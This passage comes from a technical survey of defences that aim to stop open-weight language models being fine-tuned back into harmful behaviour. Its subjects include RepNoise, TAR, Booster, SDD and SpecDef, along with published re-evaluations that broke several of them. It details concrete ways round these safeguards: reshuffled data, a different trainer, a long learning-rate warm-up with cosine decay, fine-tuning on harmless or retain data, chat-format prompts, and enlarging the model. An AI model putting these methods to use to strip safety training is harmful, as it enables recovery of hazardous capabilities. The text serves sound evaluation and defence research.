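L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R_purge(θ; D_h)

where D_h is the developer's collection of harmful examples, and α and β are positive weights. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the harmful loss up. R_purge is a penalty on any useful structure in the activations that harmful text produces.

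In RepNoise, the penalty measures how much the model's activations for a harmful answer differ from random noise. At every layer, it compares them with numbers drawn from a normal distribution, using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is near zero when two sets of samples look alike. The training data pairs each harmful question with both a harmful answer and a refusal. The penalty leaves out the activations for the question, because the question also precedes the refusal and the model still has to understand it. Another term keeps the loss on harmless text low.

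Rosati and colleagues added the noise because raising the harmful loss alone mostly changed the last layers and left the information in the earlier ones. Without the noise, the model resisted the weakest attack to some extent (0.26, against 0.47 with no defence), but it scored between 0.64 and 0.77 at higher learning rates or with 10,000 examples. With the noise, scores stayed between 0.08 and 0.13 across the same attacks. They then repeated the defence with some layers frozen so that it couldn't change them. Freezing the last dozen layers hardly mattered, but freezing roughly the first ten removed all resistance. This is good evidence that the method depends on changing the model throughout.

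The objective doesn't limit the attacker's steps or learning rate. It represents the attacker by D_h, so an evaluator should begin by changing the data. In their main results, Rosati and colleagues used the same examples for the defence and the attack, which they describe as the best case for the defender. They also withheld whole categories of harm, such as violent content or privacy violations, from the defence and then used them in the attack. The scores stayed at or below 0.14, so the defence extended to harms absent from its training data. But all the categories came from a single dataset, BeaverTails, and had similar kinds of questions and answers.

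A small experiment in the paper's appendix tests the effect of changing the source of the attack data. Fine-tuning the defended model on 100 BeaverTails examples gave a harmfulness score of 0.06, while fine-tuning it on 100 questions from another collection, HEX-PHI, gave 0.74. When Rosati and colleagues extended the defence with 230 other HEX-PHI examples, the score after a HEX-PHI attack fell to 0.01. The attack settings were the same throughout, so the original defence probably failed because it lacked HEX-PHI data. Defending with BeaverTails could even make a model more vulnerable to a different attack. After a mild attack with toxic text, the defended model scored 0.63 for toxicity and the undefended one 0.40.

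The evaluator also has to vary the strength of the attack, because the objective doesn't specify how much training would rebuild the lost information. Rosati and colleagues defeated RepNoise with familiar data by raising the learning rate to 0.0003, and in some cases by training for two epochs instead of one. They reported these failures in the appendix because they wanted the main comparison to cover settings in which other methods had some success. The main results therefore cover a narrower range of attacks than they tested.

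### Simulated attacks: TAR and Booster

The third template comes closest to putting an attacker inside the training run:

L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

SimAttack is a practice attack on the current weights, and θ′ is the model it produces. R is a penalty that depends on how this attacked model behaves, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The template can serve either strategy, depending on R. Most of these methods penalise the attacked model for becoming harmful. CTRAP instead trains the attacked model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversations, so that harmful fine-tuning should ruin the model.

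Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. To keep a model from relearning hazardous biology, they started with a version that had already unlearned it and then repeated the following procedure 750 times.

1. Pick one of six practice attackers and fine-tune the current model with it for up to 64 steps. This is the inner loop.
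2. At several points along the way, test the attacked model on hazardous text that the practice attacker did not use, and calculate the penalty and its gradient.
3. Go back to the weights from before the attack and apply the average of those gradients to them, together with a gradient that preserves performance on harmless text. This is the outer update.

TAR approximates the outer update. Calculating it exactly would mean tracing how a small change in the starting weights alters all 64 steps, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of parameters. TAR instead treats the practice attack as a fixed displacement, so it can apply a gradient calculated at the attacked weights directly to the starting weights.

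In an early version of their defence, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for keeping the attacker's loss high. The model learned to produce a very high loss for the first few steps of the practice attack, but the loss then dropped and stayed low. This met the objective on average without stopping the attacker. They switched to a penalty that pushes the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token, and the resistance then lasted for the whole practice attack. An evaluator who ran only a few steps could have mistaken the early version for a success.

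All six practice attackers used full-parameter fine-tuning, the AdamW optimiser, a batch size of 64 and one of two learning rates. They differed mainly in their data. Tamirisa and colleagues then evaluated the defence against 26 attacks of 500 steps each, adding other optimisers, schedules and batch sizes, a lower learning rate, LoRA and a dataset absent from the practice attacks. On the biology questions of WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, the defended model averaged 35.2% after the attacks, compared with 70.5% for the original model and between 61% and 66% for four other unlearning methods. This test was much broader than most defences receive, and it revealed weaknesses in some of the runs that used LoRA or learning rates different from those of the practice attackers.

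Two details affect how far the average can be trusted. First, Tamirisa and colleagues added some test attacks after these had broken earlier versions of TAR, and they changed the defence in response. One such attack trained on harmless and hazardous text in succession. Its 500-step version brought accuracy back to 58.7% before they included a 64-step version among the practice attackers, but only to 29.7% afterwards. Because this attack guided the design of the defence, it is no longer an independent test of it. Second, they mention that when hazardous knowledge stayed low after an attack, general knowledge was low too. Although TAR counts as an anchoring defence, part of its protection therefore seems to come from damage to the attacked model, which an evaluator who measured only WMDP would miss.

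Booster, from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, shows how much the length of the simulation matters. Its practice attack is a single step in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest, and the penalty is the resulting drop,

R = L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′)

For a short step of length s, this drop is approximately s times the length of the harmful gradient, so Booster favours weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat. TAR requires the model to be uninformative at many points along a longer path, whereas Booster's penalty constrains only the slope where the attacker starts. Booster's objective doesn't determine whether the flat stretch lasts for ten steps or thousands.

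Almost any real attack takes more than one step, so an evaluator of Booster should start by extending the run, and should also test the choice of optimiser. In plain gradient descent, a gradient a tenth as large produces an update a tenth as large, but AdamW's scaling largely cancels out such a uniform reduction. A defence that works by shrinking gradients could therefore look much stronger in a test with plain gradient descent than it would be against AdamW, the optimiser most attackers use.

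For TAR and similar methods, the evaluator can start from the list of practice attackers and change each property to a value that never occurs there, such as more than 64 steps, a learning rate outside the range, LoRA instead of full-parameter training, or data from a new source. Changing one property at a time shows which assumption matters. Some attacks should then combine several changes, because a defence may withstand each one alone but not all of them together.

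### Coupling harmful to benign behaviour: SDD

The fourth template has no practice attack. It ties the two kinds of behaviour together in the released model:

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

D_c is a collection of ordinary tasks, and L_couple is low when getting better at the harmful examples would make the model worse at those tasks. SEAM creates this trade-off explicitly by training the gradients for harmful and benign data to point in opposite directions, so a step that lowers the harmful loss should raise the benign loss.

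SDD, or Self-Degraded Defense, creates the link through its training data. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) randomly matched harmful questions from fourteen categories with well-written answers to something else. A request for help with bullying a child, for instance, might receive a few sentences about the novelist J.K. Rowling. They used a separate language model to compare the meanings of each question and answer, and drew a new answer if the two were too closely related. They then fine-tuned the model they were defending on about 8,000 such pairs in the usual way.

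The idea is that harmful fine-tuning has to make harmful answers more likely than the model's existing ones. An SDD model's existing answers to harmful questions are fluent, helpful text, so the attack should suppress its ability to write such text. But the attack only needs to make good answers less likely in response to harmful questions, and whether the damage spreads to ordinary questions depends on how the model generalises. Chen and colleagues support the idea by proving that capability falls in a simplified linear model for some parameter settings, but they don't establish that a real language model has those settings.

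The experiments do show a collapse in capability. After harmful fine-tuning, the MMLU score of an SDD version of Llama 2's chat model fell from 47.0% to 29.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Harmless fine-tuning raised the original score slightly, to 49.1%. In attacks with 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, none of the SDD model's answers received the highest harm rating, whereas 80% of the undefended model's did after 100 examples. However, the capability comparison includes the undefended model's score only from before the attack, so readers can't tell how much of the collapse SDD caused and how much the same fine-tuning would have caused in any model.

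An evaluator should therefore attack both models identically and plot harmfulness against capability for each. The next test is to weaken the coupling by adding ordinary examples to the attack data. The defence relies on the attacker accepting any loss of general capability, but an attacker who wants a useful model has good reason to train on both harmful and ordinary examples. If the mixture restores harmful answers and preserves capability, the coupling held only against an attacker who trained on harmful data alone. SEAM should also be tested with longer attack runs, because its gradients oppose each other at the weights reached during its own training and may stop doing so once the attack has moved the weights away from there.

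### Does a finite attacker imply a finite defence?

Zloczower and colleagues conclude from the templates that each defence prepares the model only for a limited region, set of representations, practice attack or coupling. Nothing enforces the protection after release, so they argue that enough training takes the model outside the conditions the defence covers, where the protection no longer applies.

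None of the objectives guarantees anything outside the cases it contains, so a developer who claims more needs other evidence. But models trained on a limited set of cases often do well on others. A language model can answer questions that never appeared in its training data, and resistance to fine-tuning could carry over to new attacks in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that a defence can resist attacks beyond those it was trained on. RepNoise withstood attacks using categories of harm that its developers had withheld from its training. In one test of TAR, the attacker's loss stayed high for 1,000 steps, although the practice attacks used in training lasted only 64. However, when Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack with the training examples in five different orders, the loss stayed high for the first 500 steps every time but varied widely after that. TAR's resistance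 therefore extended well beyond 64 steps, but not dependably to 1,000.

Zloczower and colleagues tested their prediction by prolonging one attack on six of the defences, and harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs. This supports the prediction but does not show why harmfulness rose. The attack may have left the region covered in training, or the defence may never have worked well inside that region. They tested no defence that relies on removing harmful information, so for RepNoise and KT-IPA the argument is based only on the form of the objective. One combination, VAA on the model Zephyr, kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, although the defended model was already much less capable than the original before the attack began.

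To settle this, researchers would have to vary the attacker assumed in training and see whether the point of failure moves with it. Suppose they train three versions of a defence against practice attacks of 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attack each version until it becomes harmful while remaining capable. If the versions fail after 160, 320 and 640 steps, the protection extends to attacks longer than those used in training, but only ten times longer, and an attacker can outlast it with modest compute. If all three fail at around 300 steps, something other than the length of the practice attack sets the limit. If all three survive 100,000 steps while the undefended model fails within 50, training against a finite attack can still produce a lasting defence, at least against that kind of attack.

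Tamirisa and colleagues ran part of this experiment. They trained versions of TAR against practice attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each version for 1,000 steps. The longer the practice attacks, the longer the attacker's loss stayed high. This favours the view that the attacker assumed in training determines how long an attack the defence can resist, even though the defence can outlast the practice attacks. But they used a single attack configuration and tracked its loss, which is an indirect measure of whether the model has regained usable knowledge. A firmer answer would need several learning rates and datasets, scores for both knowledge and general capability, and attacks chosen after the defence was complete.

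The same design works for the other templates if researchers vary ρ for Vaccine, the number of data sources for RepNoise, or the mixture of harmful and ordinary data for SDD. An evaluator with one finished model can't retrain the defence, but can still run pairs of attacks that are identical except that one falls within the developer's assumptions and the other just outside them. If the model withstands only the attack within the assumptions, as RepNoise did with its two sources of questions, the evaluator has found a limit of the defence. If it withstands neither, the developer's claim is in doubt. If it withstands both, the next pair should include an attack further outside the assumptions.

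## Repeating two published evaluations with small changes

A tester can also find weaknesses within the developer's assumptions by repeating the original evaluation with changes to details that look unimportant. Qi and colleagues did this for two defences, RepNoise and TAR, in December 2024 and presented the results at ICLR in 2025. They chose these defences because both papers give a clear threat model and a definition of failure. They attacked the developers' finished, published models, mostly within the limits the developers had set, and consulted the developers to check that they had reproduced the methods correctly. The models, versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, are now old, but the study still shows how small details can overturn a claim of durability.

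### RepNoise: shuffled data and a standard trainer

According to Qi and colleagues' summary of the original claim, a RepNoise model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The main original tests used learning rates of 0.00003, 0.00006 and 0.00008, with either 1,000 or 10,000 examples. The new tests used only these three rates because RepNoise's developers had already reported that higher rates could break the defence.

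The developers' code presented the training examples in the same order every time and always picked the most probable next token when the attacked model answered test questions, so anyone who repeated the evaluation would get the same score. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, changed nothing else and ran each attack five times. The published scores, which all came from one ordering, fell within the range of the new ones, so the original measurements were accurate. But at the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the undefended Llama 2 chat model did after the same attack.

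Next, Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face. The attacks then succeeded more consistently, and the defended model became about as harmful as the undefended one.

The two programs differ in which tokens count towards the loss. Texts in a batch have different lengths, so a program pads the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. The developers' program included the question, the answer and the padding in its loss, while the replacement counted only the answer. If a question has 20 tokens, the answer has 60 and padding brings the total to 200, only 30% of the terms in the developers' loss concern the harmful answer. A defence tested this way can look stronger than it is, because most of the attacker's training goes into predicting the question and the padding.

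The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trainer. Qi and colleagues describe the trainer as the only difference, but their appendix says they also sampled answers with some randomness in the second set of tests, which could also have changed the scores. Even so, those tests show no clear benefit from the defence, because they tested the undefended model in the same way and found no clear gap between the two models.

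They also found that 75.3% of the test set appeared in the data the developers had used to build and attack the defence. To test whether this mattered, they assembled 4,986 new attack examples and 699 new test questions, with no overlap between any of the sets. The defended and undefended models were again about equally harmful, so the overlap, though a flaw in the original evaluation, did not explain why the defence failed.

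### TAR: the best of five runs

TAR's developers had made a more ambitious claim. Their version of Llama 3 scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions, no better than guessing. They reported that this safeguard resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests against 28 attackers, each a combination of dataset and hyperparameters.

Qi and colleagues repeated four of the 28 attacks. All four trained the model for 1,000 steps with AdamW, at the same learning rate, on the biology texts that TAR was supposed to make it forget. Three updated every weight and differed only in batch size and whether they began with a 30-step warm-up. The fourth used LoRA and largely broke the defence, as it had in the original paper.

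The three full-parameter attacks looked much weaker in the original paper. Two left accuracy at about the level of guessing, and one raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues used the developers' code to run each attack five times with different seeds, the best run of each exceeded 60%. The model had scored about 71% before the developers applied TAR. As with RepNoise, the published results were within the range of the new ones.

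Picking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates success, but luck in answering the questions cannot account for a jump from 25% to 60% here. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.2 percentage points when p is 0.25 and n is 1,273, the number of biology questions in WMDP.

Tamirisa and colleagues had described an attacker who could run between 1,000 and 5,000 steps. Five runs of 1,000 steps stay within that limit, which answers another objection a developer might raise, that five runs use a larger budget than one.

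The developers' code did ask for shuffled data, but Qi and colleagues found that a later step in the program could put the examples back in a fixed order or replace the tester's seed with a default. This may explain why the developers hadn't noticed how much the results varied. In a reply added to the revised TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues report a related problem. Their test attacks used only data orders that the practice attackers had already used while the defence was being built, so they had been testing the model on orders it had already learned to resist.

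### Why a gentler start removed the protection

Even so, TAR made some of these attacks unreliable, and Qi and colleagues examined the training curves to find out why. In the first few steps of the original attacks, the loss rose sharply instead of falling. The gradients were extremely large at that point, and the researchers suspect that these gradients caused updates big enough to damage the model.

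This is plausible because all six simulated attackers used to train TAR started at the full learning rate, with no warm-up. A model can defeat such attackers by making the first full-sized updates destructive. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen something similar in an early version of TAR, which raised the attacker's loss only at the start of the attack, and they had changed the training objective to prevent it.

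If the protection depends on large early updates, making them smaller should remove it. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up from 30 steps to 100, then decayed the learning rate along a cosine curve. In units of the peak learning rate, the rates over the first ten steps add up to 10 without warm-up, about 1.8 with a 30-step linear warm-up, and 0.55 with a 100-step one. The longer warm-up therefore makes the early updates much smaller, and the model can adjust before the learning rate reaches its peak.

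With the new schedule, the spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. The attack was even more reliable with the Hugging Face trainer. Each run took about as much computation as before.

This experiment changed both the warm-up and the later decay. The longer warm-up must have removed the spike, because the decay doesn't begin until the warm-up is over, but the decay may have made the rest of the run steadier. Large gradients also may not have done the damage in the way suggested, because AdamW scales its updates, which partly offsets gradient size.

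The attack counts as adaptive because Qi and colleagues devised it after studying how the finished defence worked, but it needed no unusual technique. The standard attack that Zloczower and colleagues used also had a warm-up followed by cosine decay, so an oblivious attacker could have defeated TAR by choosing this schedule out of habit.

### Recovery from data without the forbidden content

Both defences were supposed to remove harmful information from the model. Qi and colleagues proposed a simple check on such claims. If a model has really lost an ability, training it on unrelated material should not bring that ability back.

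A model defended with RepNoise failed this check after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples. One set of examples gave the model an obedient new persona but contained no malicious requests. Another consisted of ordinary instructions and answers that an earlier method had selected as likely to weaken safety. Training on either set largely restored the model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions, and took less than half the computation of the original attack, which used 10,000 harmful examples.

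These results show that the defence is fragile, but they are weaker evidence about what knowledge the model retains. Many harmful questions can be answered from general knowledge that the developer wants the model to keep, so a model could lose everything specific to the harmful examples and still answer once it stops refusing. The check gives stronger evidence when the missing ability depends on specialised facts, as with TAR.

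For TAR, Qi and colleagues trained the model on its retain set, the texts the developers had used to preserve legitimate knowledge. The schedule again had the longer warm-up and the cosine decay. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions largely recovered, regardless of the training program. The developers' 28 attacks had included two that used the retain set, but neither had a warm-up.

The result is harder to interpret because the retain set came from a collection of texts with some relevance to biology. Tamirisa and colleagues used a language model to pick out the texts about cellular biology as the material to forget, and kept the other 42,426 as the retain set. Some of these may have taught the model facts that help with WMDP. However, in some runs, training on the retain set also restored accuracy on WMDP's chemistry and cybersecurity questions. Texts about biology could hardly have taught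 the model cybersecurity, so at least part of the knowledge must already have been in the model.

Tamirisa and colleagues had also tested harmless fine-tuning and found no such recovery. After 800 steps on economics texts, their model improved at economics and still scored 24.0% on the biology questions. But that run used a tenth of the learning rate used in the attacks described above. It shows that the safeguard survived one mild form of customisation, but it is weak evidence about harmless training in general.

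### Different prompts and missing abilities

Some of the problems were unrelated to fine-tuning. The standard WMDP test presents each question as plain text, and the tester checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability of coming next. The first TAR model the developers released scored 24.0% on the test's biology questions.

Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama 3's usual chat format, in which special markers separate the user's message from the reply. The model then tended to answer in sentences, so they used GPT-4o, and separately human readers, to identify which option each answer had chosen. They counted an answer with no identifiable choice as wrong. Accuracy was above 45% by either method. Adding only the marker for the beginning of a text, while still comparing the four letters, raised the score from 24.0% to 39.8%. The weights were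 unchanged, so the model must have retained much more of the knowledge than the standard test suggested.

The developers independently released a second model after Qi and colleagues had finished testing the first. The developers had found that the original retain set contained many biology texts, so the training had preserved some of the knowledge it was meant to remove. The corrected model scored between 24.3% and 28.1% with or without the chat format and the opening marker. The fine-tuning attacks described above succeeded against this corrected model, which Qi and colleagues used at the developers' request.

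The correction made the model less fluent. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked them by hand. The second TAR model often answered them with gibberish. Qi and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss that another language model, here GPT-2, assigns to the text. Higher values mean the text is harder to predict and usually less fluent. Average perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model's answers, 5.0 for the first TAR model's and 16.4 for the second's.

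The following scores show that the damage extended well beyond biology. All three models are versions of Llama 3, scored before any attack. Where the opening marker affected a score, Qi and colleagues generally reported the result more favourable to the model.

| Test | No defence | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge (%) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
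| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks (%) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval, programming (%) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| MT-Bench, conversation (1 to 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered (%) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests answered (%) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

Tamirisa and colleagues measured general capability with MMLU and reported a loss of about ten percentage points. The larger problem was that the TAR models had almost stopped being able to do mathematics. GSM8K requires a written solution, and the models often broke off into nonsense partway through. MMLU was a poor choice for detecting this because the model only has to prefer the right letter. WMDP's standard test also depends on a single letter, so a developer who used only these two benchmarks could miss the problem.

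Such damage also affects the capability constraint in later attacks. If an attacked model must keep 90% of the defended model's GSM8K score, it needs to score only 4.3%, and almost any badly damaged model would pass. Requiring 90% of the undefended model's score raises the threshold to 67%, which could rule out every attack because the defence had already destroyed the model's maths ability before the attack began. A tester therefore has to report how much capability the defence removed before deciding how much of the remainder an attack must preserve.

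In the last two rows of the table, both TAR models were more willing to answer harmful requests than the undefended one. Qi and colleagues suggest that the training made the model forget some of its earlier refusals.

### Twenty-eight attackers and one average

The main result in the first TAR paper was post-attack accuracy averaged over all 28 attacks. Only two of them used LoRA, and these were the ones the developers had found to break the defence. Twenty of the attacks, including both LoRA ones, trained on the same collection of biology texts with different settings.

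Some invented scores show what this does to an average. Suppose that 26 attacks fail and leave accuracy at 25%, while the two LoRA attacks raise it to 60%. The average is

(26 × 25 + 2 × 60) / 28 = 27.5

This looks like nearly complete protection, but an attacker who uses LoRA gets 60%. If the tester adds another 28 attacks that fail, the average drops to 26.25% even though the model is no safer. The average depends on how many versions of each attack the tester included.

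A tester could reduce this effect by first averaging within each type of attack. In the example, full-parameter attacks average 25% and LoRA attacks 60%, so weighting the two types equally gives 42.5%. Qi and colleagues agree that an average should account for such clusters, but they consider the worst case more important for security. An attacker has no reason to pick a method at random from the tester's list, especially when the paper shows which ones worked.

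A long list of attacks can also give a false impression of coverage if many of them are slight variations on a method that fails. The 28 attacks were varied, but none combined a 100-step warm-up with cosine decay, which later worked reliably.

### Caveats and the revised claim

Qi and colleagues examined only two defences, and for TAR they could test only the biology version, because the developers had not released the others. They credit both development groups with early progress on a hard problem, and accept that the defences may still make attacks harder and that later versions may hold up better. Their published abstract cautions against relying too heavily on such methods "in their current state". They also mostly considered attackers who fine-tune the model, whereas *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* later reported that attackers may not need to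 fine-tune at all.

Tamirisa and colleagues narrowed their claims about TAR. They first released the paper in August 2024 and last revised it in February 2025, two months after the re-evaluation. In an earlier abstract, they claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". In the version published at ICLR, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds" and replaced the statement that tamper resistance is "a tractable problem" with the more modest one that progress on it is possible.

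The experiments also changed. The earlier list had 28 attacks on the biology safeguard, 26 lasting 1,000 steps and two lasting 5,000. The revised paper has 26, with a default length of 500 steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues say resistance at that length was consistent across data orders. Average accuracy after the attacks rose from 31.3% in the earlier tests to 35.2% in the revised ones, so the defence looked slightly weaker even though the attacks were shorter. Tamirisa and colleagues also state more plainly that resistance to LoRA and to unfamiliar learning rates varies, and they thank several members of the re-evaluation team for useful discussions.

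In the revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues report results for each attack with three seeds, which addresses part of the original problem, but they still average the three scores. If an attack scored 25%, 25% and 60%, they would report about 37%, even though the attacker would keep the model that scored 60%.

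## Changing the learning rate, optimiser, data and starting weights

TAR's protection depended on a detail as small as how quickly the attacker's learning rate rose in the first hundred steps. Testers can look for similar weaknesses by changing the learning rate itself, the optimiser, the training data or the starting weights, all of which an attacker can easily change.

### How a learning rate can decide the result

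The following example is only an illustration, with one parameter and invented numbers. Let the attacker's loss be

L(θ) = ½ λ (θ − θ*)²

where θ* is the value the attacker wants to reach and λ is the curvature, which measures how fast the slope steepens with distance from θ*. The gradient is λ(θ − θ*), so each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηλ. After T steps, the fraction of the original error that remains is

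(1 − ηλ)^T

Suppose a tester always attacks with a learning rate of η = 0.01 for 100 steps. An undefended model with λ = 1 has 37% of its error left (0.99¹⁰⁰). A defence that flattens the loss to λ = 0.1 leaves 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰), so it seems to work well. But an attacker who raises η to 0.1 reduces the error to 37% in the same 100 steps. Training for 1,000 steps at the old rate would also reach 37%, but would take ten times the compute.

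Even if the tester also attacks the undefended reference at the new rate, the comparison can show a large advantage for a defence that adds no steps for an attacker who tunes the rate. With η = 0.1, the undefended model has only 0.003% of its error left after 100 steps, so the defended model still looks far better. But each model reaches θ* in a single step at its own best rate, 1/λ.

Real models have billions of parameters, and the loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. Suppose the defended model has a second direction with a curvature of 250, and the attacker must use the same learning rate for both. In the steep direction, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 250η. Once η exceeds 0.008, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots and leaves a larger error. Even the tester's original rate of 0.01 fails, because the factor is −1.5 and the error grows more than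 a millionfold in 35 steps. Just below 0.008, the attack is stable, but the flat direction improves so slowly that the attacker needs about 1,300 steps to reach 37%. No single learning rate restores the original speed, so this defence does slow the attack.

The number of steps the attack needs depends on the optimiser and on the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest, called the condition number, which is 2,500 here. Adam in effect gives each parameter its own learning rate. If the steep and flat directions each corresponded to one parameter, rates of 0.004 and 0.1 would bring the attack back to 100 steps. In a real network, a direction usually mixes many parameters, so Adam helps less. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature and would solve the example in one step, but the full table of curvatures is too big to compute for a large model, so practical optimisers only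 approximate it.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends testing with Newton's method when a defence's guarantee assumes an attacker who uses only gradients. It also recommends sweeping learning rates from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to ruin the model. If both failures occur, the useful rates lie between them.

### Defences that slow training down

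Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, ran such a sweep on ten earlier defences and unlearning methods. To try to restore hazardous biology knowledge, they trained models of about eight billion parameters, most from the Llama 3 family, on 1,020 of WMDP's biology questions, then tested them on 255 others. The table gives the average number of training steps before accuracy passed 60%, with a limit of 510.

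| Learning rate | No defence | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | not reached (46.8%) | not reached (30.7%) |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 40 | 126 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 33 | 66 |

A tester who used only the lowest rate would report that TAR had withstood the whole attack, but at five times that rate it lasted about 126 steps. TAR slowed the attack at every rate, though part of the difference is because the undefended model began at 48% and the TAR model at 29%. Training on questions from the same benchmark may have taught the models the test's format as well as the biology. Even the pretraining filter tested by O'Brien and colleagues gave different results at different rates. Accuracy was 47.6% after 510 steps at 0.00001, but passed 60% after about 126 steps at 0.00003.

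Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, and colleagues then built SpecDef, a defence based on steep directions. If the curvature of a loss never exceeds L, plain gradient descent works best at a learning rate of 1/L and can diverge above 2/L. Many language models stop learning below a rate of about 0.000001 because the updates become too small to matter. SpecDef is meant to make L so large that every stable rate falls below this floor. It changes a few weight matrices so that the loss becomes extremely steep in some directions while the model's outputs stay practically the same. Scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point.

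A multiplier controls how much SpecDef inflates the chosen matrices. With a multiplier of 10,000, every biology attack at every learning rate in the sweep diverged within about 20 steps. Rosati and colleagues defined divergence as a doubling of perplexity and counted it as a success for the defence. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons for releasing weights.

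They also attacked SpecDef with three optimisers that try to correct for uneven curvature. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each parameter, and Muon evens out the size of an update across the directions of a weight matrix. Muon did best. With a multiplier of 1,000 and the highest of its three learning rates, it passed 60% after 140 steps on average, compared with 316 steps without SpecDef. The runs varied widely, but a weak version of the defence may have helped this attacker. With a multiplier of 100,000, Muon diverged every time, and the other two optimisers failed at much lower multipliers. According to the paper, such optimisers easily undid the earlier defences.

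These results might suggest that a large enough multiplier settles the matter. Rosati and colleagues prove that it does not. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the model, meaning the greatest factor by which one of the matrices stretches an input. The theorem states that an attacker can reduce M to its k-th root,

M^(1/k)

by making the model about k times as large, without changing what it computes. If M is a million, a model three times as large brings it down to 100. If the defender makes M a thousand times larger, the attacker needs a model about four and a half times as large to reach 100 again. The defender's multiplier has to grow exponentially to keep pace with a linear increase in the attacker's cost.

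In an experiment on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing SpecDef took about four times as many parameters as the defended model had when the multiplier was 100,000. When the multiplier was 10 million, it took ten times as many, and the average training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. This would deter some people, but not an organisation with a moderate budget.

The theorem assumes that the attacker understands the defence and has the resources for the larger model. The proof covers feed-forward networks, in which each layer passes its output to the next, and extends to other common architectures under further technical conditions. A companion theorem shows that weight matrices are the only part of such a network through which a defender can raise the curvature without limit. It assumes that the input data are bounded and that the other components, such as activation functions,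 don't greatly magnify what passes through them.

Rosati and colleagues conclude more broadly that any defence that works by prolonging harmful training is open to this attack. To support this, they also have to rule out defences that trap the attacker in a poor solution or move the weights far from a harmful one. They rely on earlier theory and experiments to do so, so this part of the argument is weaker than the theorem.

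### Changing one part of the attack at a time

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, varied the data and starting weights as well as the learning rate and optimiser, mostly one at a time, to tell which change had weakened a defence. They tested four defences, mainly on image models. IMMA trains an image generator against a simulated attacker, and MIMA does this for several protected subjects at once. CLAMP shapes the model so that even long harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. CONDNUM raises the condition number of a harmful task for an image classifier, much as in the example with the steep direction.

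For the image generators, the "harmful" ability was imitating a particular artist's style, a harmless substitute that is easy to measure. The standard attack fine-tuned the generator with LoRA on 20 images. Li and colleagues compared the results with the undefended reference through the similarity gap ratio,

SGR = 100 × (U_ref − U_def) / U_ref

where U_ref is the performance on the harmful task after an attack on the undefended model, and U_def is the performance after the same attack on the defended one. A ratio of 100 would mean that the attack achieved nothing on the defended model, and zero means that the defence made no difference. A negative ratio means that the attacker did better with the defended model.

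For the image generators, U is the similarity between the model's pictures and reference pictures in the artist's style. After the standard attack on IMMA for Thomas Kinkade's style, one of the three similarity measures was 0.628 for the reference and 0.451 for the defended model, which gives a ratio of about 28. The average over all three measures was 18.43. These numbers are not percentages of attacks prevented. Even unrelated pictures can have some similarity, so a ratio of 18 may correspond to a visible failure to imitate the style. The ratio is more useful for comparing attacks on the same defence than as an absolute score.

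#### Learning rate and optimiser

When Li and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0003 and then to 0.001, IMMA's ratio for Kinkade fell from 18.43 to 5.36 and then to 0.75. CLAMP held up better for some artists. At the highest rate, its ratio had fallen from 37.18 to 23.76 for Kelly McKernan, and from 40.08 to 6.70 for Tyler Edlin. MIMA's average over four groups of artists fell from 20.77 to −5.30, so the attacker did slightly better with the defended model than with the undefended one.

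A ratio can fall because the attack on the reference got worse, which would not help the attacker, so Li and colleagues also reported the similarities themselves. For IMMA and CLAMP, the higher learning rates left the reference's similarity almost unchanged or slightly lower, while the defended models' similarity rose for every artist, so the attacks had become more effective.

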